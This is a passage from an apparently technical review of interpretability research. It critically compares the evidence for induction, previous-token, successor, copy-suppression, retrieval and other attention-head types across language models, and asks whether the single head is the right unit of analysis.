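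A bigger problem is that the models with about a billion active parameters were right on only 1–5% of the sequences before Xu removed anything. Random guessing among the 9,900 possible tokens would be right about 0.01% of the time, so these models were doing some induction. But GPT-2 124M did about four times as well as Pythia 1B, so the test is a poor measure of how well a model can do induction. A single earlier A B among roughly 250 other tokens may be only weak evidence that the text will repeat.

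Removing random heads also cut OLMoE's accuracy, from 4.80% to 1.30%, so much of its drop was not specific to induction heads. I think "causally necessary" is right in the narrow sense that when these models get the answer right, they usually need these heads to do it. This doesn't show how much worse they would do without these heads on text that repeats whole phrases. Xu's checks on web text in OLMoE and Pythia 410M gave results in the same direction, but there is no such check for Pythia 1B or OLMo 1B.

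Xu also tested whether changing the training data would change which heads form the circuit. After GPT-2 124M finished training on FineWeb, Xu continued training it on OpenWebText, another collection of web pages. The same five heads stayed above the induction cut-off throughout. This is a mild test, because both datasets are English web text and the second phase was short (about half a billion tokens).

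### How many heads specialise

Xu reports that about 17–19% of heads do identifiable specialised work, whatever the model's size. This is based partly on counting the top-ranked heads that fit one of the six standard attention patterns. In GPT-2 124M, 28 of the top 30 did (19.4% of all heads in the model), compared with 27 of 30 in Pythia 160M (18.8%) and 65 of 80 in Pythia 410M (16.9%).

But 30 out of 144 and 80 out of 384 are both 20.8%, so the result could not have been higher than that, and because most top-ranked heads fit some pattern, it was likely to be only slightly lower. Much of the constancy therefore comes from how many heads Xu chose to examine. Xu's reason for the choice is that the ranking bends at 16–21% of heads in each model. The range of sizes is also only about 3.3-fold (124 million to 410 million), not eightfold as Xu describes.

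Xu also bases the claim on the noise-floor count from the previous section, which includes every head that attends to the induction position more than chance predicts. This method counts 18.1% of heads in Pythia 160M and 18.5% in Pythia 410M, but 25.8% in Pythia 1B, 4.7% in OLMo 1B and 27.3% in OLMoE. Xu therefore limits the claim to models of the same family and similar scale. The limit on scale is needed because Pythia 1B differs from the two smaller models in its own family. The first method covers six patterns and the noise-floor count covers only induction, so their agreement on the smaller Pythia models could be a coincidence.

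The number of induction heads is similarly hard to interpret. Xu argues that it grows more slowly than the total number of heads, because it stays between 3 and 11. But the larger models in the table do not always have more heads. Pythia 1B has 128 wide heads, of which 2.3% are induction heads, whereas Pythia 410M has 384 narrow heads, of which 2.9% are induction heads. Within Pythia, the number of induction heads looks roughly proportional to the total number of heads.

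Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, counted how many heads had to be removed before a model lost 80% of its ability on a similar A B … A task. The count was 22 for Pythia 1.4B and 28 for Pythia 6.9B, but only 2, 6 and 6 for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Unlike Pythia, Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values, and Venkatesh attributes the difference to this.

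That is a plausible explanation, but Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and that separating these effects would require matched models. The families may also differ in what counts as one removal. In Qwen2.5-7B, each set of keys and values is shared by seven heads. If a removal disables a whole set, six removals disable up to 42 heads, which is more than the 28 in Pythia 6.9B.

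Venkatesh found no measurable induction circuit in Pythia 160M, where Xu had found one. I trust Xu's result more, because the intact model did worse than chance in Venkatesh's test, which left no measurable ability for ablation to reduce. The model's strongest head still scored 0.67, apparently the share of its attention on the induction position, compared with 0.77 in Pythia 6.9B.

### Previous-token heads

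Previous-token heads seem to recur about as widely as induction heads, as one would expect if most induction heads depend on them. With a cut-off twice as strict as the one for induction, Xu found eight in Pythia 1B, nine in OLMo 1B and eight in OLMoE, two to three times the number of induction heads. But in GPT-2 small, *The Anxiety of Influence* lists 11 previous-token heads and 16 induction heads, with no head in both groups. The two studies use different cut-offs, so the ratio is probably not a property of the models.

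Previous-token heads may match their textbook description more closely than any other type of head. In another comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described replacing such a head's attention in a two-layer model with attention to exactly the previous token. This recovered 99% of the performance the model lost without the head. A simple stand-in for the induction head recovered about 65%.

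Xu noticed that GPT-2 124M, Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M each have a single previous-token head with a selectivity above 20,000×. Xu suggested that this was a real regularity, but it does not hold in the larger models. Pythia 1B has two heads above a million, and OLMoE's highest score is 5,178×, with two others above 2,000×. These extreme values probably come from dividing by an attention share close to zero, in which case they mean little.

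Removing the previous-token heads eliminated induction in OLMo 1B, as it did in Pythia 1B, and nearly did so in OLMoE, where accuracy fell to 0.3%. This supports the claim that previous-token and induction heads are related in the same way in all three models, which is Trott's relational axis. But some heads in OLMo 1B and OLMoE are in both circuits, so the experiment removed some induction heads directly. Xu also seems to have reused the random control from the induction experiment, since the accuracies are identical, although a properly matched control would have removed more heads, from different layers.

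### Differences among induction heads

Most surveys repeat a random sequence once, so each token has only one earlier copy. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from *Richard III* seven times in a row and studied a cluster of induction heads in layer 15. Head 1 attended mostly to the latest repetition, head 6 to the first, and head 4 to all of them about equally. Head 7 also spread its attention across the repetitions, but included the tokens around each matching position. A test with one repetition would not reveal the differences between heads 1, 4 and 6.

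Saanum and Schulz then scrambled the words of the third repetition, and heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to it. In another test, they made three scrambled versions of the phrase and showed each one three times in random order. Most of the heads came to favour earlier copies of the same version. They suggest the heads adapt through something like a prediction-error signal.

A simpler explanation is that these heads match on several preceding tokens. The three versions contain the same words in different orders, so a longer match would pick out the right version once it had appeared before. Smaller models are known to have induction heads like this. In Scherlis's replication, letting the stand-in match on two tokens recovered another 10% of the lost performance. Saanum and Schulz examined attention in a single model and did no ablations, so their results do not show whether the model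 depends on this type of head.

Some heads copy individual tokens and others copy whole words. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* tests for both kinds in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. Its prompts repeat a random sequence that ends in a word of several tokens, and stop after the first token of the repeated word. Each head's output just before the repeated word is copied into a run where other tokens replace the first half of the prompt. Concept copiers, the heads that copy whole words, are those that raise the probability of the word's second token. Because that token is two positions ahead, such a head is probably carrying the whole word. Token copiers are the heads that raise the probability of the next token when random tokens replace the word.

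In all four models, there was little overlap between the strongest heads of each kind. However, L11H2 in Llama-2-7b, the third-strongest token copier, also attends to the ends of words.

Ablation distinguished the two kinds of head more clearly. In Llama-2-7b, removing the token copiers destroyed the model's ability to copy lists of random tokens but left translation intact. Removing the concept copiers hurt its performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms but not on literal copying. With 32 token copiers removed, the model paraphrased a passage it would otherwise have repeated word for word, and Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

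This is stronger causal evidence than Xu's, because the models can do the task reliably before the ablation. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b gave similar results, but the effect of removing token copiers was less clear in Pythia-6.9b. Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others, which might explain the difference, but nobody has tested this.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes a more abstract kind of induction head. The prompts contain sums whose answers are all one too high, and the model has to continue the pattern. In Llama-2 7B, the circuit includes seven previous-token heads and six "function induction" heads, which carry over the "add one" step instead of a token. Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3 8B have broadly similar circuits. In these models, previous-token heads therefore also work with a form of induction on a task where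 copying an earlier answer would be wrong.

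## Successor, copy-suppression and other less common head types across models

Researchers can find the induction heads in almost any language model by running it on a repeated string of random tokens, which helps explain why they have surveyed so many models for them. Each of the rarer head types needs its own test. These tests have been run less often, and they differ more in what they show.

### Successor heads

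Gould and colleagues identify successor heads from a model's weights, without running the model on any text. They start with a list of tokens that have a natural successor: numbers up to 200, number words up to "twenty", "first" to "tenth", letters, and the days and months with their abbreviations. For each head, they then compute

$$M = W_U \, W_{OV} \, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

Here $W_E$ is the embedding matrix, $\mathrm{MLP}_0$ is the model's first MLP, $W_{OV}$ is the product of the head's output and value matrices, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. Each column of $M$ shows how much the head would raise or lower the logit of every token in the vocabulary if it attended only to one particular input token. For the input "Monday", the head passes if "Tuesday" gets a higher value than any other day. The head's succession score is the share of listed tokens on which it passes, and a head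 that scores above one half counts as a successor head.

Random guessing would be right for about one day in seven and one number in 200, so a head is unlikely to reach one half by chance. But numbers make up about two thirds of the list, so a head that can only increment numbers might pass. The score also ignores the QK circuit, so it shows what a head would write after attending to "Monday" but not whether it ever attends there. Xu instead picked candidates by their attention and found that the top one in Pythia 1B attends mostly to the previous token.

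Gould and colleagues found heads above the cut-off in all three model families they tested, but none in GPT-2 Large. In Pythia-1.4B, head L12H0 scored eight times as high as the next-best head, and most of the paper's detailed analysis concerns L12H0.

Gould and colleagues studied how a single head can increment numbers, months and ordinal words. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a vector as a sum of a few features from a learned dictionary, on the output of the first MLP. For each number, they looked for the feature whose removal most reduced the probability of the next number. Numbers with the same last digit tended to share this feature, which Gould and colleagues call a "mod 10" feature. Within a group such as 3, 13, ..., 93, an average of 58.5% of the tokens had the same most important feature. When they passed only the feature for 3 through the head, the head raised the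 scores of numbers ending in 4.

The features carry over to other series to some extent. A linear probe trained to read the last digit from number tokens was also right for 94 of 102 tokens from series it had not seen, including months and Roman numerals. Gould and colleagues also edited the head's input. Subtracting the feature for 5 from the representation of "fifth" and adding the feature for 7 made the head promote "eighth". When the new digit was higher than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. Downward edits usually failed, because the head is biased towards larger numbers and the features do not account for this bias. The edits did not work for days or letters.

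The mod 10 features are therefore only part of the explanation for L12H0. Gould and colleagues found the same features in Pythia-2.8B and in a GPT-2 Medium model from Stanford. They conclude that successor heads use similar features in all cases, but they show the features only in these two models and the one containing L12H0, none of which is a Llama.

They also tested what L12H0 contributes on ordinary text. On 128 passages from the Pile, they replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with its average, and looked at the places where L12H0 did more than any other head to raise the correct token. About 43% of these were succession in the strict sense, 24% were acronyms (the head attends to "Defense" and promotes a token ending in D), and in 19% the correct token came later in a series than something the head attended to. In the converse test, on 64 passages that contained numbered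 lists, L12H0 contributed more than any other head every time.

This evidence fits weak universality, since models of different designs often develop a head that increments, and at least some of them represent numbers similarly. GPT-2 Large is a counterexample to the strong version if the cut-off is fair. Performance on Roman numerals, which the list leaves out, also differed between models. The best heads scored well in all the Pythia models tested, which had at least a billion parameters, while the original Llama-7B did poorly.

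### Copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues described one head, L10H7 in GPT-2 small, in much more detail. Both parts of copy suppression, attending to a predicted token and lowering its logit, are visible in the head's weights.

For the OV circuit, they computed the same matrix as Gould and colleagues. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, the token's own logit was among the ten that L10H7 lowered most when it attended to that token. For the QK circuit, they built a query from a token's unembedding vector, which is roughly what the residual stream contains when the model predicts that token, and compared it with keys for every token in the vocabulary. In 95.7% of cases the best match was the token itself. GPT-2 small uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so a head that attended to copies of the current token might have given the same result. However, the match was much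 weaker when the query encoded a current token instead of a predicted one, which is evidence against that explanation.

The figure of 76.9% comes from an unusual ablation, which removes everything the head does except copy suppression. McDougall and colleagues kept only the part of the output that lowers the logit of the token the head attends to. They kept it only for the 5% of context tokens that the model most strongly predicted at that point. They measured how far the model's predictions then moved from the original ones, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The share of the head's effect explained is

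$$1 - \frac{\bar{D}_{\text{copy suppression kept}}}{\bar{D}_{\text{head removed}}}$$

where each $\bar{D}$ is an average over ordinary web text. For the 1% of positions where L10H7 mattered most, the share rose to 88.1%. These numbers cover the head's direct effect on the output, which accounts for most of its effect on the model's loss. McDougall and colleagues did not explain when the head suppresses a token or how strongly.

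McDougall and colleagues have much thinner evidence from other models. They ran the QK test on every head in GPT-2 Medium, and the two heads that stood out were among the three with the strongest effect against the right answer on the IOI task. Across several GPT-2 and Pythia models, they also compared how much a head suppresses names in IOI with how much it lowers the token that an induction head would raise on repeated random tokens. Among heads with positive scores on both measures, the two scores correlated strongly. This suggests that these heads tend to suppress copying in general, including on IOI. The Pythia examples were weaker than those in GPT-2, and McDougall and colleagues say they have no mechanistic account of copy suppression outside GPT-2 Small.

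Similar effects can also come from a different mechanism. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes copy-suppression heads in very small models that learned to sort lists. These heads slightly adjust what the copying head does, but they work in parallel with it and so cannot read its output. They belong with L10H7 under a behavioural definition. They do not fit the definition of McDougall and colleagues, which requires a head to respond to what earlier layers have predicted, as L10H7 does.

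### Why copy suppression can help or hurt on the same task

In GPT-2 small, L10H7 makes the model worse at IOI. By layer 10, name-mover heads have already raised the logit for "Mary", the correct answer, which also appears in the context. L10H7 therefore attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit, though not by enough to change the model's top prediction. However, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) reports that copy-suppression heads in Pythia models help with IOI.

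Both results can come from the same operation. Suppose that a head lowers a token's logit by $s$ for each unit of attention it pays to that token. Let $a_M$ be its attention to "Mary" and $a_J$ its total attention to the two mentions of "John". The model's preference for the right name then changes by

$$\Delta(\ell_{\text{Mary}} - \ell_{\text{John}}) = -s\,a_M + s\,a_J = s\,(a_J - a_M)$$

The head helps if it attends more to "John" and hurts if it attends more to "Mary". Which name it attends to more depends on what the earlier layers have predicted. Tigges and colleagues explain that in Pythia, the earlier layers already predict both names strongly by the time the copy-suppression heads act, and that these heads lower the prediction of the name that appears more often.

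This explanation is plausible, but the paper provides little direct support for it. The appendix that Tigges and colleagues refer to contains only the definitions of their scores. They count a head as a copy-suppression head if copy suppression explains more than 10% of its effect, which is lenient compared with the 76.9% it explains for L10H7. They also describe tracing the circuit through training using only heads whose ablation hurt performance on IOI, which would exclude any copy-suppression head that works against the right answer.

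Dahiya and Blondin (2026) provide better measurements in *Copying Before Suppression*. In three Pythia models, they replaced each head's output with its average and picked the head whose replacement most reduced the model's preference for the right name. They then checked where that head attends.

| Model | Head | Attention to the second "John" | Fall in the logit difference when replaced | Accuracy when replaced |
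|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | L8H9 | 0.93 | 2.66 | 78% |
| Pythia 410M | L12H12 | 0.34 | 1.76 | 90% |
| Pythia 1B | L11H0 | 0.53 | 1.59 | 99% |

Accuracy here is the share of prompts on which the model prefers "Mary" to "John", so 50% is chance. All three heads also directly lower the repeated name's logit. Dahiya and Blondin copied each head's matrices from the finished model into an early checkpoint that still preferred "John" on average. This reversed the average preference in all three models. In Pythia 160M, the logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85.

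This is strong evidence that each of these models has a head that helps by lowering the prediction of the repeated name, but weaker evidence that the head does so by copy suppression. Copy suppression requires the head to attend to "John" because earlier layers predict "John". S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small also attend from the end of the sentence to the second "John", so this attention pattern is consistent with both types.

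The selection procedure also matters, because it picks the most helpful head in each model, whereas McDougall and colleagues studied a head that earlier work had flagged as harmful on IOI. Dahiya and Blondin also found helpful heads in two GPT-2 models from Stanford, where replacing the selected heads reduced the logit difference by 1.93 and 1.51, but they do not claim that the mechanism there is the same. Copy suppression can clearly help or hurt, but it is less clear that GPT-2 and Pythia differ consistently in this respect.

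### Retrieval heads

To find retrieval heads, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used a "needle in a haystack" test. They hid a short sentence, such as one about the best thing to do in San Francisco, in a long unrelated text and asked the model a question that the sentence answers. As the model wrote its answer, they recorded which token each head attended to most. A head retrieves a token if that token lies in the hidden sentence and is the same as the one the model is writing. The retrieval score is

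$$\frac{\text{number of needle tokens the head retrieves}}{\text{number of tokens in the needle}}$$

averaged over about 600 tests, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten different depths. Heads that score above 0.1 count as retrieval heads. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) uses essentially the same definition.

Wu and colleagues tested four model families (Llama-2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5) at sizes from 6 billion to 34 billion parameters. They also tested Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model. In every model, about 3–6% of heads scored above 0.1, while 45–73% scored zero. The narrowness of the 3–6% range depends partly on the choice of 0.1 as the threshold, as with Xu's 50× cut-off for induction heads.

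The evidence covers fewer independent cases than models, because several models are variants of others, with longer contexts or further training as chatbots, and Mixtral probably started from Mistral's weights. Each variant's head-by-head scores correlated above 0.8 with its base model's, so the variants mostly inherited their retrieval heads.

The correlation between families was below 0.1, which Wu and colleagues attribute to different training recipes. But the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so a low correlation would be likely even if the families had very similar retrieval heads. The result shows that retrieval heads do not share positions across families, but not how similar they are in other respects.

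The causal evidence for retrieval heads is better than for successor heads. Wu and colleagues disabled the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, and every model's score on the needle test fell below 50 out of 100. Disabling random heads lowered scores much less. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, disabling retrieval heads also reduced scores on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%. It made little difference when the model answered from what it had learned in training, without step-by-step reasoning.

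However, retrieval heads may not be a separate type from induction heads. Once a model has written the first word of the hidden sentence, an induction head will attend to the word that followed it in the original text. That is usually the word the model writes next, so the induction head counts as having retrieved it. Only the first few tokens of the answer clearly require more than induction, because there the model has to use the question to find the sentence. Some retrieval heads are also more general than others. In every test, 12 heads in a long-context version of Llama-2-7B and 36 in a long-context version of Yi-6B retrieved at least one token. Weaker heads were active only for some words or contexts.

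### "Universal" heads in the first layers

In March 2026, Bair, Xu and colleagues reported "universal heads" in several Llama and Qwen models (*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*). "Universal" here means that a head matters for many tasks within one model, whether or not it recurs in others.

Bair and colleagues looked for heads that a model needs for one specific skill. They set the outputs of random groups of heads to zero, recorded the model's accuracy, and used sparse regression to estimate each head's contribution. In some models, the method identified the same few heads for several unrelated skills. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing only L1H29 reduced accuracy by 81 percentage points in mathematics, 63 in coding and 38 on general benchmarks. Without this head, the model repeated one sentence of its reasoning, or answered every question on one coding benchmark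 with the same function for testing whether a number is prime.

They found such heads in all three Llama models they tested and in two of the three Qwen2.5 models, always in the first two layers. The Qwen heads fit the label less well. Removing L0H27 from Qwen2.5-14B lowered coding performance by 45 points but general benchmark performance by only 2. Removing L0H3 from Qwen2.5-7B lowered coding performance by 44 points and general benchmark performance by 5, but improved performance on the swearing and rhyming tests by 21 points.

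The agreement among the Llama models is also weaker evidence of universality than it seems. L1H29 and L1H31 are universal heads in both Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B, a match that would be unlikely if the models had been trained separately. They probably match because Meta made the 1B and 3B models by pruning Llama-3.1-8B, so the three models are closer to one independent case than to three.

The function of these heads is also unclear. Bair and colleagues examined attention patterns only in Llama-3.1-8B, and found that L0H31 attends overwhelmingly to the first token. They tentatively suggest that it may help set up attention sinks. Attending to the first token is too common to identify a type by itself. Xu classes 43–78% of heads as first-token heads in three models with about a billion active parameters.

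Harm to many tasks when heads are removed does not establish a shared function either, because later layers depend on how early layers process the input. When Xu removed five random heads at a time from the first layer of OLMo 1B, accuracy at continuing series such as days and numbers fell by an average of 57.5 points. Setting head outputs to zero, as Bair and colleagues did, can also exaggerate the damage compared with replacing them with an average.

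### The evidence for each type

The table includes induction and previous-token heads for comparison. "Causal test" means that researchers intervened on heads of that type and measured the effect on the model's output.

| Type | Models checked | Criterion | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Anthropic's 34 models, about 40 open models and several newer families | Attention on repeated random tokens, sometimes also copying | Yes, in some models with up to 8 billion parameters |
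| Previous-token | GPT-2, Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE, among others | Attention to the previous token | Yes, in models with about a billion active parameters |
| Successor | GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2, 31 million to 12 billion parameters | Succession score above one half, from weights alone | Only for L12H0 in Pythia-1.4B |
| Copy suppression | GPT-2 small and Medium, and several Pythia models | Weights and ablation in GPT-2 small; QK test in GPT-2 Medium; effects on IOI and repeated tokens in Pythia | Yes in GPT-2 small; in Pythia 160M, 410M and 1B, for heads that lower the repeated name |
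| Retrieval | Llama-2, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and Qwen1.5, 6 billion parameters and up | Retrieval score above 0.1 | Yes, with random heads as a control |
| "Universal" | Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, and Qwen2.5-3B, 7B and 14B (none reported in Qwen2.5-3B) | Damage to several unrelated tasks when removed | Yes, but the damage is also the criterion, and the function is unknown |

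## Whether the single head is the right unit to compare

The table above classifies whole heads. Counting heads by type makes sense if each head has one main function and each function sits in one head or a few, but nothing in a transformer's design guarantees this. All the heads in a layer add their outputs to the same residual stream, and the training loss depends on that sum, however the heads divide the work. Two models could therefore perform the same functions but divide them differently among their heads, and a survey of heads would make their mechanisms look more different than they are.

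*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this attention superposition. The idea comes from work on MLP neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated things because a network represents more features than it has neurons. In attention, superposition would mean that one function is spread across several heads and that one head takes part in several functions.

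### One function across two heads

Suppose a 256-token text contains A B … A, and the model will predict B only if B's logit rises by at least 5. Two heads attend weakly to B, and both also affect the logit of an unrelated token C:

| | Attention to B | Selectivity | Change in B's logit | Change in C's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.15 | 38× | +3 | +3 |
| Head 2 | 0.15 | 38× | +3 | −3 |
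| Together | 0.30 | 77× | +6 | 0 |

Neither head reaches Xu's 50× cut-off for induction, so a survey would count no induction heads in the model. Head 1 would also do badly on a copying test, since it raises C as much as B. But the two heads' outputs add up to 6 for B and cancel for C, so the model copies correctly. A second model that did the same thing with one head, putting 0.30 of its attention on B, would count as having an induction head. Ablating either head in the first model would reveal the pair, because B would then gain only 3.

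A toy network in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) learned a similar arrangement. The researchers invented five attention heads with sparse attention patterns and sparse OV weights, then trained a network with only two heads to match their combined output. The network could mix the five attention patterns into its two heads in any proportions, and it settled on a regular geometric arrangement much like the one that neurons in superposition form. With dense OV weights, superposition mostly disappeared. Because the network was given the five attention patterns, the experiment does not show that a real model could compute such blended patterns. A reader commenting on *An OV Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* noted that the task in one toy example divides naturally between two heads, so a model that uses both may just be doing a separate part of the task in each.

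Pythia-160M has a milder case. He et al. found a unit in it that performs induction only for the word "you" and draws almost equally on heads L5H0 and L5H7. Xu nearly eliminated induction in this model by removing L5H0 and L8H2, so L5H7 seems to help with induction on ordinary text without belonging to that circuit.

### Several functions in one head

In *HeadVis*, Anthropic researchers Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 across a large body of text and found that it has three unrelated functions. Earlier work had described it as measuring the width of a line by attending from one newline to the previous one. The head also joins the pieces of split words, attending from "ability" back to "interpret", and the two pieces into which the tokenizer splits years, attending from "776" to "1" in 1776. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along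 which data vary most, separated the three behaviours into distinct clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs. Even so, the researchers learned only by testing individual years that the head attends strongly for 1000 to 1986 and not for later years.

Luger and colleagues point out that a head can have several functions without superposition. A neuron outputs a single number, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart. A head writes a vector with many dimensions and can put each function's output in a different direction. Researchers can still compare models that contain such heads if they let a head belong to several types.

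Deciding how many functions a head has is harder. Another Haiku head selects the answer to multiple-choice questions, but the text that activates it most includes no multiple-choice questions. It also picks out relevant content when the model classifies sentiment or writes dialogue. Luger and colleagues traced its attention to pairs of features, much as *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) had done. The head's key weights map many kinds of "this is the relevant content" feature close together, although those features are nearly unrelated in the residual stream. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one general function, but they are not fully convinced.

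The same question arises for two late heads in models with about a billion active parameters, L12H8 in OLMo 1B and L12H14 in OLMoE. Xu lists each as both an induction head and a top-five name-mover candidate. Each head could have two functions, or it could have a single function, copying whichever earlier token is likely to come next, that induction tests and the IOI task detect in different ways.

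### How attention sinks distort the count

Assigning each head only its highest-scoring type lets attention-sink behavior hide the other types. Xu classified heads this way and labelled 43–78% of them as first-token heads in the three models with about a billion active parameters, but only 20% in GPT-2 124M. *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, also by Xu, gives 54% rather than 43% for the lowest of the three, so even the first-token count is uncertain.

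If each head gets only one label, a head such as L11H14 in Pythia 410M counts only as a first-token head, although it also passes the cut-off for induction. As sinks become more common, the number of heads in every other class falls, even if those heads still do the same thing. Comparing head types between GPT-2 124M and OLMo 1B this way would mostly measure how much attention goes to sinks.

Screening every head for each function separately avoids the problem. Xu found 11 induction heads in Pythia 410M this way, instead of one, and ablation supports the longer list. Removing only three heads left the model with some ability to do induction (0.85% accuracy), while removing all 11 left it with none. However, a head can then appear under several types, so the counts no longer add up to the number of heads.

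Labels also depend on where in the text researchers measure attention. Xu classified the heads of GPT-2 124M at the last token and then repeated the test at four other positions. Seven of nine previous-token heads kept their label at all five positions, as did 11 of 14 heads that attend mostly to the current token.

There is some evidence that models can do without most of their first-token attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that further training to make GPT-2's attention sparse reduced first-token attention to about zero from layer 5 onwards, while it stayed high through the later layers of the original model. Copying in the sparse versions of GPT-2 and OLMo also relied on fewer heads. This fits the view that a head attending to the first token is usually inactive. But the extra training changes the model, so the smaller circuits may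 not be the ones the original used.

### Decomposing attention into finer units

If the head is the wrong unit, one alternative comes from He et al., who train a replacement for each attention layer. The replacement takes the same input and learns to reproduce the same output, but has many more heads. In Pythia-160M, each replacement layer has about 6,000 heads instead of 12, and in Llama-3.1-8B it has about 32,000 instead of 32. Each new head can write in only one direction, and only the 64 most active (128 in Llama) contribute at any token.

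The units found in Pythia-160M include ones for induction, name-moving, succession, copy suppression and attention sinks. Many are much narrower than the corresponding heads. Some, for example, perform induction only for last names or only in Italian. The examples from Llama are mostly of new types. Some units respond to a topic, such as the presidency, and attend to words about it from all later tokens. Others do arithmetic. Given the prompt "36+62=", three units attend to the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 activates all three.

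He and colleagues also measured how many original heads it takes to account for 90% of each Pythia unit's output. About half the units need one head, a quarter need two, and a quarter need three or more. In their main text, they report that about 25% of units extend over several heads, which matches only the share that needs three or more. These figures describe the replacement, which may divide the work differently from the model. Groups of 64 units share a QK circuit, and in one test the replacement left about 11% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained. Early attempts also failed to find units that work together as previous-token and induction heads do, a relation that Trott considers part of the definition of induction heads.

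In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested more directly whether functions are spread across heads, using an 18-layer model at Anthropic. They trained 100,000 units that could each combine the attention patterns of several heads, and compared them with units that could each use only one head. To reach the same error, the single-head version needed two to four times as many active units, and its units more often linked tokens with no obvious relation. Induction was an exception, because the induction units relied mainly on known induction heads. A related experiment on layers 4 and 10 suggests that some functions also extend across layers. Decomposing the two layers together required about half as many active features as decomposing them separately, at the same error. The team presents all these results as preliminary.

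*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into small pieces, trained so that the model needs only a few of them on any input. One head, L1H1, looks like a textbook previous-token head and puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token. But one piece of the layer's query weights and one piece of its key weights together produce attention to recent tokens in most of the layer's heads. Removing that query piece sharply reduced this attention in every head that showed it. The query piece also combines with a different key piece to direct attention to punctuation and line breaks.

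This shows that L1H1 does not account for all of the model's previous-token behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the heads share one function. The query piece is active on 97% of tokens, and the heads mostly read different parts of the residual stream, so the layer may contain several previous-token heads that rely on a common signal and move different information. Luger and colleagues, writing a month later, say there is no confirmed example in a real language model of a feature that extends over several heads. They are looking for a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but clear from a few heads together, so heads that each visibly attend to the previous token would not qualify.

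Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tie each piece of the weights to a feature that it reads or writes. In GPT-2 small, they found pieces for induction in L5H5, duplicate-token detection in L3H0 and S-inhibition in L8H6, the same heads that Wang and colleagues had assigned to these roles. Deleting one query piece and one key piece from L8H6 suppressed most of its attention to the repeated name. Since the analysis follows the known IOI circuit, it provides little evidence on whether other heads contribute.

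Cao and colleagues also tested the method of Bushnaq and colleagues on one weight matrix each from Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. A language model had to pick the odd one out among five examples, four of which activated the same piece. It succeeded 20% and 22% of the time, about chance, compared with 62% and 57% for Cao and colleagues' own method. Although they developed the competing method, their result is a reason not to extend the findings on the 67-million-parameter model to larger ones.

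Known types reappear among finer units, some in more than one model. Pythia-160M, GPT-2 small and Anthropic's 18-layer model all have induction units, and the first two also have name-moving units. Both Pythia-160M and the 67-million-parameter model have previous-token units. This is consistent with weak universality, but the studies used different methods, and researchers were partly looking for types they already knew. None of the studies matched units one by one between models, as others have done with features in Pythia and Mamba. Finer units also do not give a better count. Luger and colleagues note that methods which limit each unit to one output direction split induction and succession into many units, when each might be better understood as a single behaviour.

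### What whole-head ablations can settle

The best argument for comparing whole heads is that removing a few of them can have a large and specific effect. Xu tested Pythia 1B on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a number above 32. Removing five heads selected for this task reduced accuracy by 69 percentage points. Removing five random heads from the same layers, in ten separate draws, did not change accuracy. Effects like this would be very unlikely if functions were spread thinly across most heads.

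However, a small group of heads can share a function. Xu's 51-million-parameter model retrieved a secret code from its prompt with 84% accuracy. Removing its four retrieval heads one at a time lowered accuracy by 1, 4, 7 and 25 points, about 37 in total, but removing them together lowered it by 69. The heads partly compensate for one another, so testing them singly would understate their effect. Removing all four also raised the model's loss on its evaluation text from 1.71 to 1.82, about as much as removing four other heads from the same layer (1.80), so they probably have other functions too.

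To justify comparing models by their heads, researchers would need to show that removing heads of one type mainly harms that type's function on ordinary text, and that the number of such heads does not depend heavily on the cut-off. Xu's results support the first condition for induction in OLMoE, but the number of heads counted in Pythia 1B does depend heavily on the cut-off.

Researchers who prefer finer units would need to split a real head, such as the one in Haiku with three functions, into parts that each perform one function and together reproduce the head's output. Luger and colleagues list this as an open problem. For universality, researchers would also need to show that two models are more similar in these parts than in their heads. If so, some of the differences between models in surveys of heads would reflect how functions are distributed among each model's heads, not which functions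 the model has.

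## Where in the network each head type sits

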